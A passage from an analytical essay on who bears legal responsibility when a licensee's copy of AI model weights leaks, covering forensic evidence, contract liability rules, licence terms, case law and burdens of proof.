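If a program always erased itself completely, $d$ would be zero, and a clean search would not be evidence for or against a break-in. The defence's theory explained why there was no trace of a Trojan but gave no reason to think there had been one. This may have been enough in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to remove reasonable doubt, although Brenner and colleagues think the mere possibility of a Trojan should not create such a doubt.

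Other defendants had better evidence. An expert found a Trojan on Karl Schofield's computer and concluded that it was responsible for the illegal images there, so British prosecutors dropped the charges. Eugene Pitts, an American accountant, blamed a virus for more than $630,000 of income missing from his tax returns, but the virus apparently had not affected any of the returns he prepared for clients. A jury acquitted him too, but the selective damage is a good reason to doubt his story.

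Brenner and colleagues suggest treating the computer like a house where someone has fired a gun. Before blaming the owner, the police would look for a forced door and find out who else had been inside. On a computer, investigators would:

- list the programs that accept connections from outside, and check how well passwords protected the machine;
- look for unknown programs among those that start automatically, and scan for known malware;
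- work out, if they find malware, what it could do, when it arrived and whether it ever ran;
- look for signs of wiping or altered logs, if they find none;
- note how long the computer was in use before the examination, because normal use gradually overwrites deleted files.

Wiping files often leaves traces. If entry 20 in a computer's list of files is all zeros and the entries on both sides are intact, somebody may have erased it on purpose. A wiping program also can't wipe itself, so examiners may be able to recover it. But these traces could come from an innocent hospital routinely wiping old patient files or from an employee wiping evidence of the leak.

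If C says that an intruder copied the weights, examiners can use these tests to check both for malware and for whether the intruder reached the right server while the leaked version was on it. Records of a particular employee uploading the file are better evidence than an attempt to prove that no intruder could have done it. Rasch (2004), a former head of the US Justice Department's computer crime unit, adds that audit logs and strong login checks help to answer the Trojan defence.

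### A staged break-in and a real one

Sharp went further than blaming a stranger and posed as an anonymous attacker himself. In January 2021, while working on the team repairing the damage, he sent his employer a ransom note asking for 50 bitcoin. According to the Justice Department, he also altered how long the company's systems kept their logs and renamed records of his sessions so that colleagues would seem responsible. A court later sentenced him to six years in prison.

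Ransom notes and damaged logs are weak evidence for telling an outside attack from an inside leak when the suspect is an administrator who could have produced them. Mandiant finds that skilled intruders clear logs too. Ransom notes and damaged logs do count against an accident such as a lost drive.

C's excuse is harder to test when it points to a real break-in that had nothing to do with the leak. Suppose a thorough search of C's network has a 20% chance of finding an unrelated intrusion, whoever leaked the model. If hackers did steal the weights, the search also has a 60% chance of finding their traces. The probability of finding at least one intrusion is then $1-0.4\times0.8=0.68$ after a theft of the weights and 0.2 after an inside leak. The ratio is 3.4, so finding an intrusion raises even odds to a 77% probability of theft. This supports C's account, but an inside leak is still quite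 possible.

If the examiners then establish that the intruder reached only the billing system, the probability of theft falls to 29%, as it would after a clean search, because they have looked for a theft of the weights and found none. A licensee that announces a breach without describing its extent may therefore get more credit than it deserves. For example, any of Fireworks' thousands of customers could truthfully have said in October 2026 that their supplier had been breached, though the breach affected the data of only some of them.

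### Independent examiners and early copies

C has most of the evidence about itself and can choose what to hand over. Suppose C's own staff would blame hackers after 80% of real thefts and 40% of inside leaks, because some would be guessing or covering up. They would then be twice as likely to blame hackers after a theft as after a leak, so their doing so would raise the probability of theft from 50% to 67%. Suppose independent examiners would be more cautious and blame hackers after only 60% of thefts and 4% of leaks. They would be 15 times as likely to blame hackers after a theft, so the same finding from them would raise the probability from 50% to 94%. These numbers are invented, but they show how independent examiners can identify fewer thefts and still help an honest licensee more.

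Independence also keeps suspects out of the investigation. Sharp was on the team that dealt with his own theft, and C would naturally ask its administrators for help first. Outside examiners can interview each administrator separately, before anyone settles on a story. Brenner and colleagues recommend asking early who else can use the computer and whether it has ever had a Trojan, so that a suspect has a harder time blaming an invented Trojan later.

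If C pays an outside firm, decides which machines it may examine and edits its report, the developer has reason to doubt the firm's independence and discount its findings. C and the developer could instead choose the firm together and agree on the questions before the work begins. This would also protect C's patients, because the examiners could read the logs without passing medical records to the developer.

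All of this depends on the logs still existing when the examiners arrive. If the copying happened on 20 March and the developer called on 15 June, a 90-day log would still contain the entry, but C's systems would delete it about three days later. C should therefore stop automatic deletion on the day of the call and have someone other than the suspected administrators copy the logs. If C immediately gives the developer a hash of that copy, anyone can later check that the copy hasn't been altered, and the developer doesn't need to see the contents. The hash can't reveal changes made to the logs before they were copied.

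C's staff could also destroy evidence by switching off the server to keep an intruder out. Brenner and colleagues point out that a computer loses the contents of its memory when it loses power, so malware that runs only in memory would be lost. Staff can avoid this by disconnecting the server from the network and copying its memory before switching it off. If a hosting company ran the model, it needs the same request on the same day, and so does the cloud provider from which it rents its machines. C may have to send the provider's request through the hosting company, and the provider's logs will continue to expire in the meantime.

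## What does a licensee owe for a copy it failed to protect?

Suppose an intruder stole C's copy through a server that still had its factory password. C guarded the model badly but did not leak it, and the developer has still lost control of the weights. Whether C has to pay depends on what it promised about the copy's security or, if it promised nothing, on the general law.

A licensee can be at fault for leaking the model, for failing to protect it, for both or for neither. If its managers sell the weights from a secure server, it is at fault only for the leak. If hackers steal the weights from a hospital with excellent security, the hospital is not at fault. The developer can enforce a duty to protect the copy without knowing who took it, as the Academy can under its contract for award voters. But such a duty can also make a licensee liable for a stranger's crime, so the parties need to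 decide how strict to make it.

### Three rules for a contract

C and the developer could agree on any of these:

- A strict rule: C pays whenever its copy gets out, whoever took it.
- A fault rule: C pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.
- A theft exception: C pays for a leak unless it shows that somebody stole the copy.

To compare them, suppose a leak would cost the developer 100 and has a 10% chance of happening during the licence. C can cut that chance to 4% by spending 3 on a precaution, such as moving the weights to a locked-down server. (The numbers are invented.) The precaution reduces the expected loss from 10 to 4, which saves 6 at a cost of 3, so the two parties together are better off if C takes it.

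C will look only at its own costs, though. Suppose for now that every leak would be a theft, that C could always show this, and that reasonable care means taking the precaution:

| Rule | C's expected cost without the precaution | C's expected cost with it | Does C take it? | Loss left with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Yes | 0 |
| Fault rule | 10 | 3 | Yes | 4 |
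| Theft exception | 0 | 3 | No | 10 |

The strict rule and the fault rule both make the precaution worthwhile for C. C bears the remaining expected loss of 4 under the strict rule, and the developer bears it under the fault rule. The parties can partly offset this difference through the licence fee, since C would want a discount of about 4 before accepting the strict rule.

The fault rule here uses the American judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. A second precaution that cost 5 and cut the chance of a leak from 4% to 2% would reduce the expected harm by only 2. C would not be careless to skip it, and even under the strict rule, C would have no reason to buy it.

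The strict rule works less well if C can't pay for the whole loss. Let $A$ be the most that C could pay. Under the strict rule, the precaution lowers C's expected payment from $0.10A$ to $0.04A$, so it is worth its cost only if

$$0.06A>3,\quad\text{or}\quad A>50.$$

Under the fault rule, the precaution removes all of C's liability, so it is worth its cost if $0.10A>3$, or $A>30$. A licensee that could pay at most 40 would therefore take the precaution under the fault rule but skip it under the strict one, although the strict rule sounds tougher. A clause capping C's liability at 40 would have the same effect. A developer that negotiates a strict rule but concedes a low cap may therefore end up with a less careful licensee.

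The theft exception works better if C can't always prove a theft. Let $t$ be the share of leaks that C could prove were thefts, and suppose the precaution prevents every kind of leak equally well. C pays for the rest, so the precaution saves it $6(1-t)$, which is more than 3 only if $t$ is below one half. Verizon attributes most healthcare breaches to outsiders, so a hospital with good logs might prove theft more than half the time. The exception also gives C an incentive to spend money on recording break-ins instead of preventing them.

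The rules also require different amounts of evidence. Under the strict rule, a correct match is nearly enough. Under the fault rule, the parties need to know how C protected the copy, and under the theft exception they need to know whether somebody stole it, which is much harder to establish. Who has to produce that evidence is a separate question that can decide the case.

### Terms in real licences

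The public licences for restricted model weights have more to do with sharing than with security.

Google's terms for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, come closest to the arrangement between C and its developer. Google gives the weights to non-commercial researchers who fill in a request form. The form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, states that applicants "must not publish or share" the weights outside their organisation. Each file contains "a unique identifier specific to this form submission", and Google may keep time-stamped records of downloads to investigate violations.

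The form also asks whether the applicant plans to give colleagues access, for instance through a shared computing cluster. Boston University tells its researchers to answer no, so a match there should lead to one researcher's copy. At a university that ran a shared copy, a match would lead to whoever filled in the form for everyone.

A ban on sharing the weights does not require a licensee to keep them secure. A researcher whose laptop is stolen has not shared anything. The form also prohibits users from "allow[ing] others to use" the weights commercially, and a lawyer for the developer could argue that a researcher who left the laptop unlocked had allowed such use. The more natural reading is that having the weights stolen does not count as allowing their use. The form's list of key terms includes no security standard and no duty to report a theft.

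Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, the research licence for the model that appeared on 4chan in 2023, has the same gap. It has no clause on confidentiality, security or reporting a leak. Users agreed not to "permit, assist or cause any third party" to misuse the software. The other terms are surprisingly loose for a model that Meta handed out case by case. Users could "reproduce, distribute" and adapt the software for their own non-commercial research, as long as they included the licence and a copyright notice with each copy they passed on. The definition of the software covers programs and algorithms but doesn't mention weights by name.

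Meta would probably have had a claim against a researcher who deliberately posted its model on 4chan, since that is hard to describe as research, but a researcher whose copy was stolen had not clearly broken any license term.

Users of LLaMA agreed to indemnify Meta, which means covering certain losses of Meta's. The indemnity applies to claims arising from a user's "access to or use of" the software or from a violation of the licence. If somebody used a stolen copy to harass people and a victim sued Meta, Meta could try to make the researcher who had lost the copy cover its losses, though the claim would be only weakly connected to that researcher's own access. The indemnity covers losses from claims and investigations, so Meta could not easily use it to recover sales lost because the model was free online. Users also had to notify Meta promptly of such claims, but that duty did not extend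 to reporting a leak.

Google DeepMind's newer *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which cover a model that makes predictions from DNA sequences, are looser about sharing. Users may pass the weights to other non-commercial organisations, and are "solely responsible" for what happens with them afterwards. The terms also set no security standard and impose no duty to report a leak. However, they let either side sue until at least two years after it knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. This would help in a leak case, because a thief's delay in posting the file would not use up the developer's time to sue.

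These are all standard terms for free research models. A developer that sells copies of its best model to a few customers has more to lose and can negotiate, so its contracts may well be stricter. Companies rarely publish such contracts. If a developer wants C to keep the copy safe and report a suspected theft within a day or two, it has to write those duties into the contract, because a ban on sharing doesn't require C to do either.

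### What counts as reasonable care?

Even a proven weakness in a company's security may not show that the company was careless. Leading Market Technologies, an American marketing company, hired Silverpop to send advertising to its confidential list of email addresses. Hackers got into the part of Silverpop's network that held the list. Leading Market argued that the list had lost its market value, but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Silverpop in *Silverpop Systems, Inc. v. Leading Market Technologies, Inc.* (2016).

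Leading Market pointed to weaknesses in Silverpop's intrusion detection system. But Winston & Strawn's *Court rules vendor not liable for damages after data breach* explains that Leading Market offered no evidence of the industry's standard of care or of how the system fell short of it, so its negligence claim failed. A developer that discovers C's factory password would have an easier time, but for subtler faults it would need an expert to explain what a competent hospital does.

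The contract claim failed because the two companies had waived consequential damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a breach of contract, and the court put the lost value of the list in that category. According to Data Protection Report's *Recent case highlights the dangers of consequential damage waivers in IT contracts* (2016), the waiver barred all damages from the breach.

Stolen weights are like a stolen list of addresses, in that the owner still has the original and the loss comes from other people having it too. A similar waiver in C's contract could leave the developer with nothing, even after proving that C was careless. The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, and a court might classify the losses differently under another contract. Still, a developer could easily end up agreeing to such a waiver. The LLaMA and AlphaGenome terms both exclude consequential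 damages, but only for claims against the developer, and a hospital's lawyers could reasonably ask for the same protection in return.

A contract can avoid the argument about standards by naming one. In a 2024 report called *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
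|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations |

RAND wrote these levels for companies that develop leading models, and a court would not have to treat them as the legal standard for a hospital. Level 3 would be a sensible starting point for C, since criminals and its own staff are the most likely sources of a leak. Requiring Level 5 of a hospital would have much the same effect as the strict rule, because almost any successful theft would put C in breach.

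Under a standard like this, the culprit's identity matters again. A theft by a teenager with a list of factory passwords would show that C fell below Level 3, but a theft by a foreign intelligence service would not. If nobody knows who the intruder was, examiners can still check whether C had taken the measures RAND recommends, such as keeping few copies of the weights, limiting access to them and monitoring the machines that hold them.

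The new American state laws on AI safety don't set a standard for C. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models, not on a hospital that only runs a licensed copy. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

### If the contract is silent

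A developer with no custody clause could sue C for negligence. C could reply that the thief caused the loss, but American courts don't accept this defense automatically. A crime generally doesn't excuse someone who failed to take a precaution meant to prevent it, and hospitals put passwords on servers to keep out intruders like this one.

The kind of loss is often a bigger obstacle, because many American courts refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, especially between companies that could have dealt with the risk in their contract. A leak injures nobody at the developer and destroys none of its property, so C would probably raise this defense early.

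A claim for breach of confidence in English law would also give the developer little help. In 2018 hackers installed malware on tills at the retailer Dixons Carphone and may have reached the data of about 14 million people. One of them sued for up to £5,000. 4 Pump Court (2021), a set of barristers' chambers, reports that the High Court dismissed his claims for breach of confidence, misuse of private information and negligence. The judge held that the first two don't impose "a data security duty" on whoever holds the information, because they require "a positive action" by the holder. By that reasoning, C would breach the developer's confidence if it published the weights, but not if it lost them to a hacker.

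The customer could still continue with a claim under data protection law, which required companies to secure personal data. A developer would have no such claim over its weights, because they are not personal data. It might do better than the customer in negligence, though. The retailer argued that negligence should not apply because data protection law already covered its conduct, and a licensee that failed to protect a model containing no personal data could not say the same.

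### Trade secrets and copyright

Trade-secret law fits a deliberate leak much better than a theft from C. Under the main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the defendant must have acquired, disclosed or used it improperly and known, or had reason to know, of the wrongdoing. The intruder who took C's copy would meet the test for defendants, and so might a rival company that built a product on a file it knew to be stolen. But C received its copy lawfully, and if hackers took it, C did not disclose it in any ordinary sense.

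The requirement of reasonable measures can also hurt the developer. If the developer sued that rival company, the rival could argue that the developer wasn't keeping its weights secret because it shared them without security terms. A custody clause in C's contract therefore strengthens the developer's case against others and gives it a claim against C.

Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. American copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets the numbers automatically, although people choose the data and design the model. If copyright does apply, a manager, employee or intruder who published the weights would infringe it directly. It is harder to say whether C would be liable for infringement by the employee or intruder.

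The US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) makes that unlikely. Sony and other music companies paid a firm to look for people who shared songs illegally. Over about two years, the firm sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices, each with an IP address. Like a fingerprint in a model, an IP address identified a customer's account but not a person. If the account belonged to a coffee shop, Cox could not tell who in the shop had shared the song.

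Sony complained that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $100,000 per work.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the decision against Cox. All nine justices agreed with the result, and seven joined the main opinion. Under that opinion, a company that provides a service is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended the service to be used for infringement, not merely because it knew that some customers infringe. The copyright owner can show intent by proving that the company actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no other substantial use.

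A hospital whose copy was stolen had less to do with the infringement than Cox, which knew about the infringement and kept the connections running. A later court could treat a licensee differently from an internet provider, but the Cox majority wrote that it was "loath to expand" liability for other people's infringement.

Copyright law also holds a defendant vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. A lower court had already rejected this claim against Cox because Cox gained no direct financial benefit from its users' infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. C can supervise its employees but normally earns nothing if one of them posts the model online, and it can't supervise an intruder.

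Even a successful copyright claim might bring in little. Unless the developer proved its actual losses, it could get at most $150,000 per work, as Warner Bros. did from Caridi. If a court counted a model as one work, that would be a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs to train.

### An employee with a grudge

If one of C's employees leaked the copy, the developer may have another claim. In copyright and in other areas of law, an employer can be vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was not at fault. The main issue in the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020) was how far this liability extends to a deliberate leak.

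Andrew Skelton was an internal auditor at Morrisons, a British supermarket chain. In July 2013 he received a warning for minor misconduct and came to hold a grudge. That November, Morrisons asked him to send the payroll data of its entire workforce to its outside auditors, as he had done the year before. He sent the data but also kept a copy on a USB stick. In early 2014 he put the details of nearly 100,000 employees on a public website and then sent them anonymously to three newspapers, posing as a member of the public who had found them. One of the newspapers told Morrisons about the leak.

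Skelton had planned to blame a colleague. Nicholls (2020), in *No vicarious liability for a 'personal vendetta'*, recounts that Skelton bought a pay-as-you-go phone and created a false email account with the colleague's name and date of birth. An investigator who traced the leak only as far as that account would have accused an innocent person. Skelton eventually went to prison for eight years.

Thousands of employees sued Morrisons. At the 2017 trial, the judge considered the company's own conduct separately from Skelton's. *Landmark judgment in group litigation data leak claim*, by 5RB, the barristers' chambers that represented the employees, reports that he found only one failing in how Morrisons had protected the data, and that this failing had not caused any loss. Morrisons was therefore not directly liable. The same reasoning could help C. If C had left its backups unencrypted but the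 thief took the weights from the main server, the unencrypted backups would not have caused the leak.

The trial judge nevertheless held Morrisons vicariously liable for what Skelton did, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It asked whether the leak was so closely connected with Skelton's authorised work that a court could fairly treat it as part of his job. His job was to send the data to the auditors, not to put it online. The job gave him the opportunity to leak the data, but neither that nor an unbroken chain of events from the task to the leak was enough to make Morrisons liable. The court also gave great weight to the fact that he was pursuing a "personal vendetta" and not his employer's business.

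Motive can therefore decide whether C is liable even when everyone agrees which employee copied the file. 5RB's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020) distinguishes an employee who is furthering the employer's business, "however misguidedly", from one on "a frolic of his own". If an engineer at C foolishly puts the weights on a public site so that a partner hospital can download them, the engineer is acting for C's benefit, and C may well be liable. If the engineer uploads the same file to the same site in revenge for a bad appraisal, C probably isn't liable. Mistral's "over-enthusiastic employee" could fall on either side, depending on whether the employee was trying to help the employer's project or to make models freely available.

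Most American courts would probably reach the same result as the UK Supreme Court, by asking whether the employee acted within the "scope of employment". Under a widely used version of that test, an act is outside that scope if the employee was pursuing an independent course of conduct and did not mean to serve the employer at all. California's courts are more willing to hold employers liable. They ask whether the wrong grew out of the job and was a foreseeable risk of that kind of business, and they don't require that the employee meant to help the employer. A grudge that began with a disciplinary hearing, which did not count against the employer in the UK case, might count against one in California. This could matter because many AI companies are based there.

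The Morrisons employees had to rely on vicarious liability because the company itself had done so little wrong. A developer can avoid that argument with a custody clause that makes C pay for any leak, whether its engineer was vengeful, foolish or bribed. If C promised only reasonable care, the developer has to look at how C supervised the engineer and whether one person should have been able to copy the file alone.

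## Who has to prove how the copy got out?

Suppose C's licence makes C pay for a leak by its managers or staff but not for a theft, and doesn't specify who has to prove which it was. On the invented percentages used earlier, the two were equally likely before anyone looked at C's logs. If no more evidence turns up, a court has to decide against whichever side has the burden of proof.

The burden of proof has two parts. The side with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence leaves the court undecided. The side with the burden of production loses a point unless it offers enough evidence for the court to consider that point. The two burdens can fall on different sides. For example, the developer might have to persuade the court that an insider leaked the copy, while C has to produce its logs. The evidence is rarely exactly balanced, so the burden of production may matter more in practice,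 because it affects whether the court sees those logs.

### Whose internet connection?

Courts have often dealt with traces that don't identify the person responsible, mainly in file-sharing cases, where an IP address leads only to a subscriber.

The company behind the film *The Cobbler* traced several downloads to an address in Oregon. The subscriber, Thomas Gonzales, ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors used the same connection. According to *IP Address Subscriber Isn’t Liable for Copyright Infringement by Users*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the company spoke to Gonzales, concluded that he probably wasn't the infringer and sued him anyway. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case in 2018. Justia's summary, *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), explains that identifying the subscriber "solved only part of the puzzle", because several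 people may use one connection. The company also needed a fact connecting Gonzales himself to the downloads. His failure to police the connection wasn't enough to make him liable for what others did with it. The company had to pay more than $17,000 of his legal fees.

Another federal appeals court seemed to take the opposite view. Strike 3, a film company, had traced 22 acts of infringement over about a year to one IP address, and wanted the internet provider to name the subscriber. The trial judge refused, partly because a relative or roommate might have been responsible. Rao's opinion in *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe* (2020) reversed that decision. Rao reasoned that infringement over such a long period suggested somebody with continuous access to the connection, so the subscriber was at least plausibly to blame.

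The two decisions are consistent because they concern different stages of a case. As Rao points out, the court in Oregon had let the film company identify Gonzales and question him before it dismissed the claim. Strike 3 had not yet been able to identify or question anyone. If its subpoena led to a coffee shop or a library, its claim might fail too. A trace can therefore be enough to start an inquiry but not enough to win the case afterward.

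C is more like the care home than a private household, since many people work there and the leak of one file is a single event. A fingerprint also proves less than an IP address in one respect, because it doesn't show that anyone posted the weights from C's network, whereas the address shows which connection somebody used to share the film. But unlike Gonzales, who had promised the film company nothing, C signed a licence.

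### The German duty to explain

German courts expect more of the subscriber. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described their approach in *Bastei Lübbe* (2018). The copyright owner has to prove the infringement. The court then presumes that the subscriber did it, unless someone else could have used the connection at the time. Even then, the subscriber has a "secondary burden" to explain who else had independent access and could have been responsible.

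In that case, a publisher had traced a shared audiobook to Michael Strotzer's internet connection. He denied sharing it and said that his connection was secure and his computer had been switched off. He said his parents also had access to the connection but, as far as he knew, didn't have the audiobook or use file-sharing software. If all of this was true, it is hard to see who could have shared the book. A leak is similarly hard to explain if the licensee insists that its staff are honest and its security is strong.

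A Munich court dismissed the publisher's claim because Strotzer had named his parents as possible culprits. The appeal court was inclined to hold him liable, but it thought that German protection of family life let a subscriber name a relative and say no more. The CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow this, because the publisher would then be unable to prove who was responsible. National courts must be able to order a party to produce evidence it controls, subject to the protection of confidential information. They don't need this power if the copyright owner has another effective remedy, such as holding the subscriber liable in such a situation.

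The German duty has limits. In another case, parents knew which of their children had shared a music album but refused to tell the court, which ordered them to pay. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, upheld the order in *Constitutional complaint regarding disclosure of family internet usage in filesharing cases* (2019). It explained that the parents could stay silent to protect their child, but they then risked an unfavourable finding of fact, because a copyright owner generally has no way of learning how a family used its connection.

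Courts ask less of subscribers who don't know the culprit. TorrentFreak's *Parents Must Identify Pirate Kids Or Pay Their Fines, Court Rules* reports that these subscribers don't have to monitor their relatives or search the family's computers. In a Berlin case covered in TorrentFreak's *Court: Accused Pirate Doesn’t Have to ‘Spy’ on Family Members*, a father had done enough by questioning his household, even though nobody confessed.

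The German presumption is a poor fit for a leaked model because it applies only if nobody but the subscriber could have used the connection, and somebody other than C's managers could almost always have reached C's copy. The secondary burden fits much better because C can say who had access and what its logs show, and it can't invoke the protection of family life to avoid searching its own servers. Its employees still have privacy rights, so a search of their personal phones would be harder to justify.

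### Bank cards

A bank's records may show that somebody used a customer's card and PIN, but not who. If the customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive requires the bank to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. Even then, the recorded use of the card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent.

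The EU is replacing this directive with a regulation. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds that a payment isn't authorised if a third party used stolen credentials to make it without the customer's consent. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October but the European Parliament still had to vote. The regulation will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, so banks will have to follow the older rule until then.

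C is like the cardholder in one respect, because a mark assigned to C doesn't prove that C consented to the leak, just as the use of a card doesn't prove that its owner consented to the payment. But C is more like the bank in that it holds most of the relevant records, so the rule would be a poor reason to excuse C from producing its logs.

The comparison fits C's employees better. If C's log shows that an administrator's account read the weights file, that administrator is in the cardholder's position. Somebody used the right password, and C, which wants to blame the administrator, holds all the records. C should have to produce more than the log entry before it dismisses or sues the administrator.

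### Lost suitcases

The law of bailment covers goods that one person hands to another for safekeeping or some other purpose. If a passenger gives a coach company a suitcase and never gets it back, English courts make the company pay unless it proves that it took reasonable care. The passenger doesn't have to find out what happened to the suitcase, because the company had it when it disappeared.

American courts often shift only the burden of production to the keeper. The US Supreme Court did this in 1941, after a barge sank with a cargo of molasses and nobody could show why. The unexplained sinking was evidence against the barge company, but the cargo's owner still had the burden of persuasion and lost. In a bailment claim over a vanished suitcase, an English court would normally resolve doubt about the cause of the loss against the keeper.

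A developer probably couldn't use bailment directly. C hasn't lost anything in the ordinary sense, since it still has the file on the server and could return it in perfect condition. Bailment also depends on possession, and the English Court of Appeal held in 2014 that the law doesn't recognise possession of an electronic database. A courier who loses a drive may be liable as its keeper, but most of the developer's loss comes from the copying of the drive's contents.

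The reason for the rule still applies, though. When a suitcase goes missing, something went wrong while the keeper had it. Likewise, when a copy that leaked after delivery is correctly matched to C, something went wrong with C's copy, at C or at one of its suppliers, and C is better placed than the developer to find out what. A developer that wants the bailment rule to apply can write it into the licence.

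### Should the licensee have to explain?

The best argument for making C explain how the copy got out is that C controls the evidence and decides how much of it exists. C chooses how long to keep logs, how many people can reach the weights and which supplier hosts them. If the developer had to prove an inside leak without C's help, detailed logs could only hurt a licensee whose staff might leak the model, so its safest course would be to record as little as possible. C also agreed to take the copy and could have bargained over the risk, unlike a subscriber whose flatmate shares a film.

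The best argument against making licensee C prove how the copy got out is that the evidence may not exist even if C did nothing wrong. A skilled intruder may use a real password, wipe the logs and leave. If C has to prove a theft, the victims of the most skilled thieves will lose most often, however careful they were. Some of the records may belong to a cloud provider that C has no contract with. A small licensee may also lose to a developer because it can't afford a long investigation and the developer can.

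Suppose there are 100 leaks, 50 of them thefts and 50 by licensees' own managers or staff. Licensees could prove 30 of the thefts, and could convincingly fake a theft after 5 of the inside leaks. Without the licensees' records, developers could prove only 10 of the inside leaks.

A third possibility is to make licensees produce their records and then leave the burden of persuasion with the developer. Suppose that 45 of the 50 theft victims could produce full records, and so would 40 of the 50 licensees with an inside leak. With those records, developers could prove 24 of the 40 inside leaks. Licensees who didn't produce records would lose. If developers never won against a theft victim who had produced its records, the results would be:

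| Rule | Theft victims who have to pay | Inside leaks that go unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| The licensee must prove a theft | 20 | 5 |
| The developer must prove an inside leak without the records | 0 | 40 |
| The licensee must produce records, then the developer must prove an inside leak | 5 | 16 |

These numbers are invented, and different ones could favour a different rule. The third rule leads to 21 mistakes, only slightly fewer than the 25 under the first, but far fewer of them fall on victims. Its advantage over the second rule depends on how much the records help. If C's logs covered only a week, the developer would be nearly as badly off as with no logs at all.

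### A presumption that C can rebut

This third rule is known as a rebuttable presumption. The court assumes something until the other side produces evidence against it. For a leaked model, it could work like this:

1. The developer proves the match and the delivery record.
2. The court presumes that C is responsible for the leak under its licence.
3. C rebuts the presumption by listing who could reach the weights, handing over the relevant logs and reporting the results of a proper search, including what its suppliers found.
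4. The developer then has to persuade the court, using those records and anything else it has.

C doesn't have to identify a thief or even prove there was one. But it can't just say that hackers might have done it. The CJEU decided the same about subscribers who just name a relative. The German secondary burden is probably the closest existing model. The US Federal Rules of Evidence have a similar default for civil cases, in which a presumption shifts the burden of production to the other side but not the burden of persuasion.

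The court should presume only that C is responsible for the copy, not that C's managers released the model on purpose, since a match gives no reason to single them out. The presumption is justified partly on practical grounds, because C has the evidence and the presumption gets C to produce it.

An independent examiner could read C's logs on the court's behalf, so C doesn't have to show them to the developer. The EU rule on producing evidence protects confidential information, and American courts can order the parties to keep it private. If a licence requires C to produce records but doesn't specify who may read them, the parties could easily spend the first month after a leak arguing about that.

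### What if the logs are missing?

If C's logs are missing, a court should ask when they disappeared and why. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party has to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence once it expects a lawsuit. If it fails to, the evidence can't be recovered and the other side suffers as a result, the court may order measures to repair the harm. It may presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. C's logs could be missing in several ways:

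- They expired before the developer called, when C had no reason to expect a dispute. Under the American rule, C would normally face no penalty.
- They expired after the call because nobody switched off automatic deletion. C was careless, so the court could let the developer present evidence about the loss or make C pay for extra forensic work.
- Somebody at C deleted them after the call to hide what had happened. The court could presume that they showed an inside leak, or even decide the case against C.
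- An intruder or a guilty employee wiped them before anyone noticed the leak. C didn't choose this, and a court might have to decide whether to treat the employee's act as C's own.

The American rule leaves a gap, because a licensee could set its logs to expire after a day and truthfully say it wasn't expecting a dispute. The licence can close it by specifying how long C must keep logs. The new EU payment regulation has a similar rule for certain services that access people's bank accounts. Under the Council of the EU's text, those services must record the data they access through the bank's customer interface, give the logs to regulators on request and delete them three years after creating them.

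If C agreed to keep logs for a year but kept them for only 90 days, the presumption should stand. If C kept everything it had promised to keep and the relevant entry had still expired, the developer should bear the consequences, because it agreed to too short a period.

Deleting logs may justify a penalty even when it is weak evidence of who leaked the model. If somebody wipes the logs after 30% of inside leaks and 20% of thefts, wiped logs are 1.5 times as likely after an inside leak, which raises the probability of an inside leak only from 50% to 60%. A court may still want to decide the case against a licensee that wiped its logs deliberately, because otherwise licensees could gain by destroying evidence. That reasoning applies only to C, so if C's managers wipe the logs, the court should not hold it against an administrator whom those logs might have cleared.

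### How much proof does each step need?

A developer that has just read C's mark in a leaked file has to decide what to do that day, usually long before any court is involved. The amount of proof it needs depends on how much harm it would do by being wrong. Let $p$ be the probability of the fact that would justify a step, $L$ the harm of taking the step if that fact is false, and $B$ the harm of not taking it if the fact is true. The step is worthwhile if

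$$pB>(1-p)L,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{L}{L+B}.$$

If an unnecessary request to save logs would do 1 unit of harm and losing crucial logs would do 19, the developer should make the request when there is more than a 5% chance that the logs matter. For criminal punishment, the eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If $L$ is ten times $B$, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Courts don't use such a number, but the difference between the thresholds shows why the same evidence can be enough to justify a request to save logs but far too weak to justify criminal punishment.

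| Step | What has to be true | Is a match enough? |
|---|---|---|
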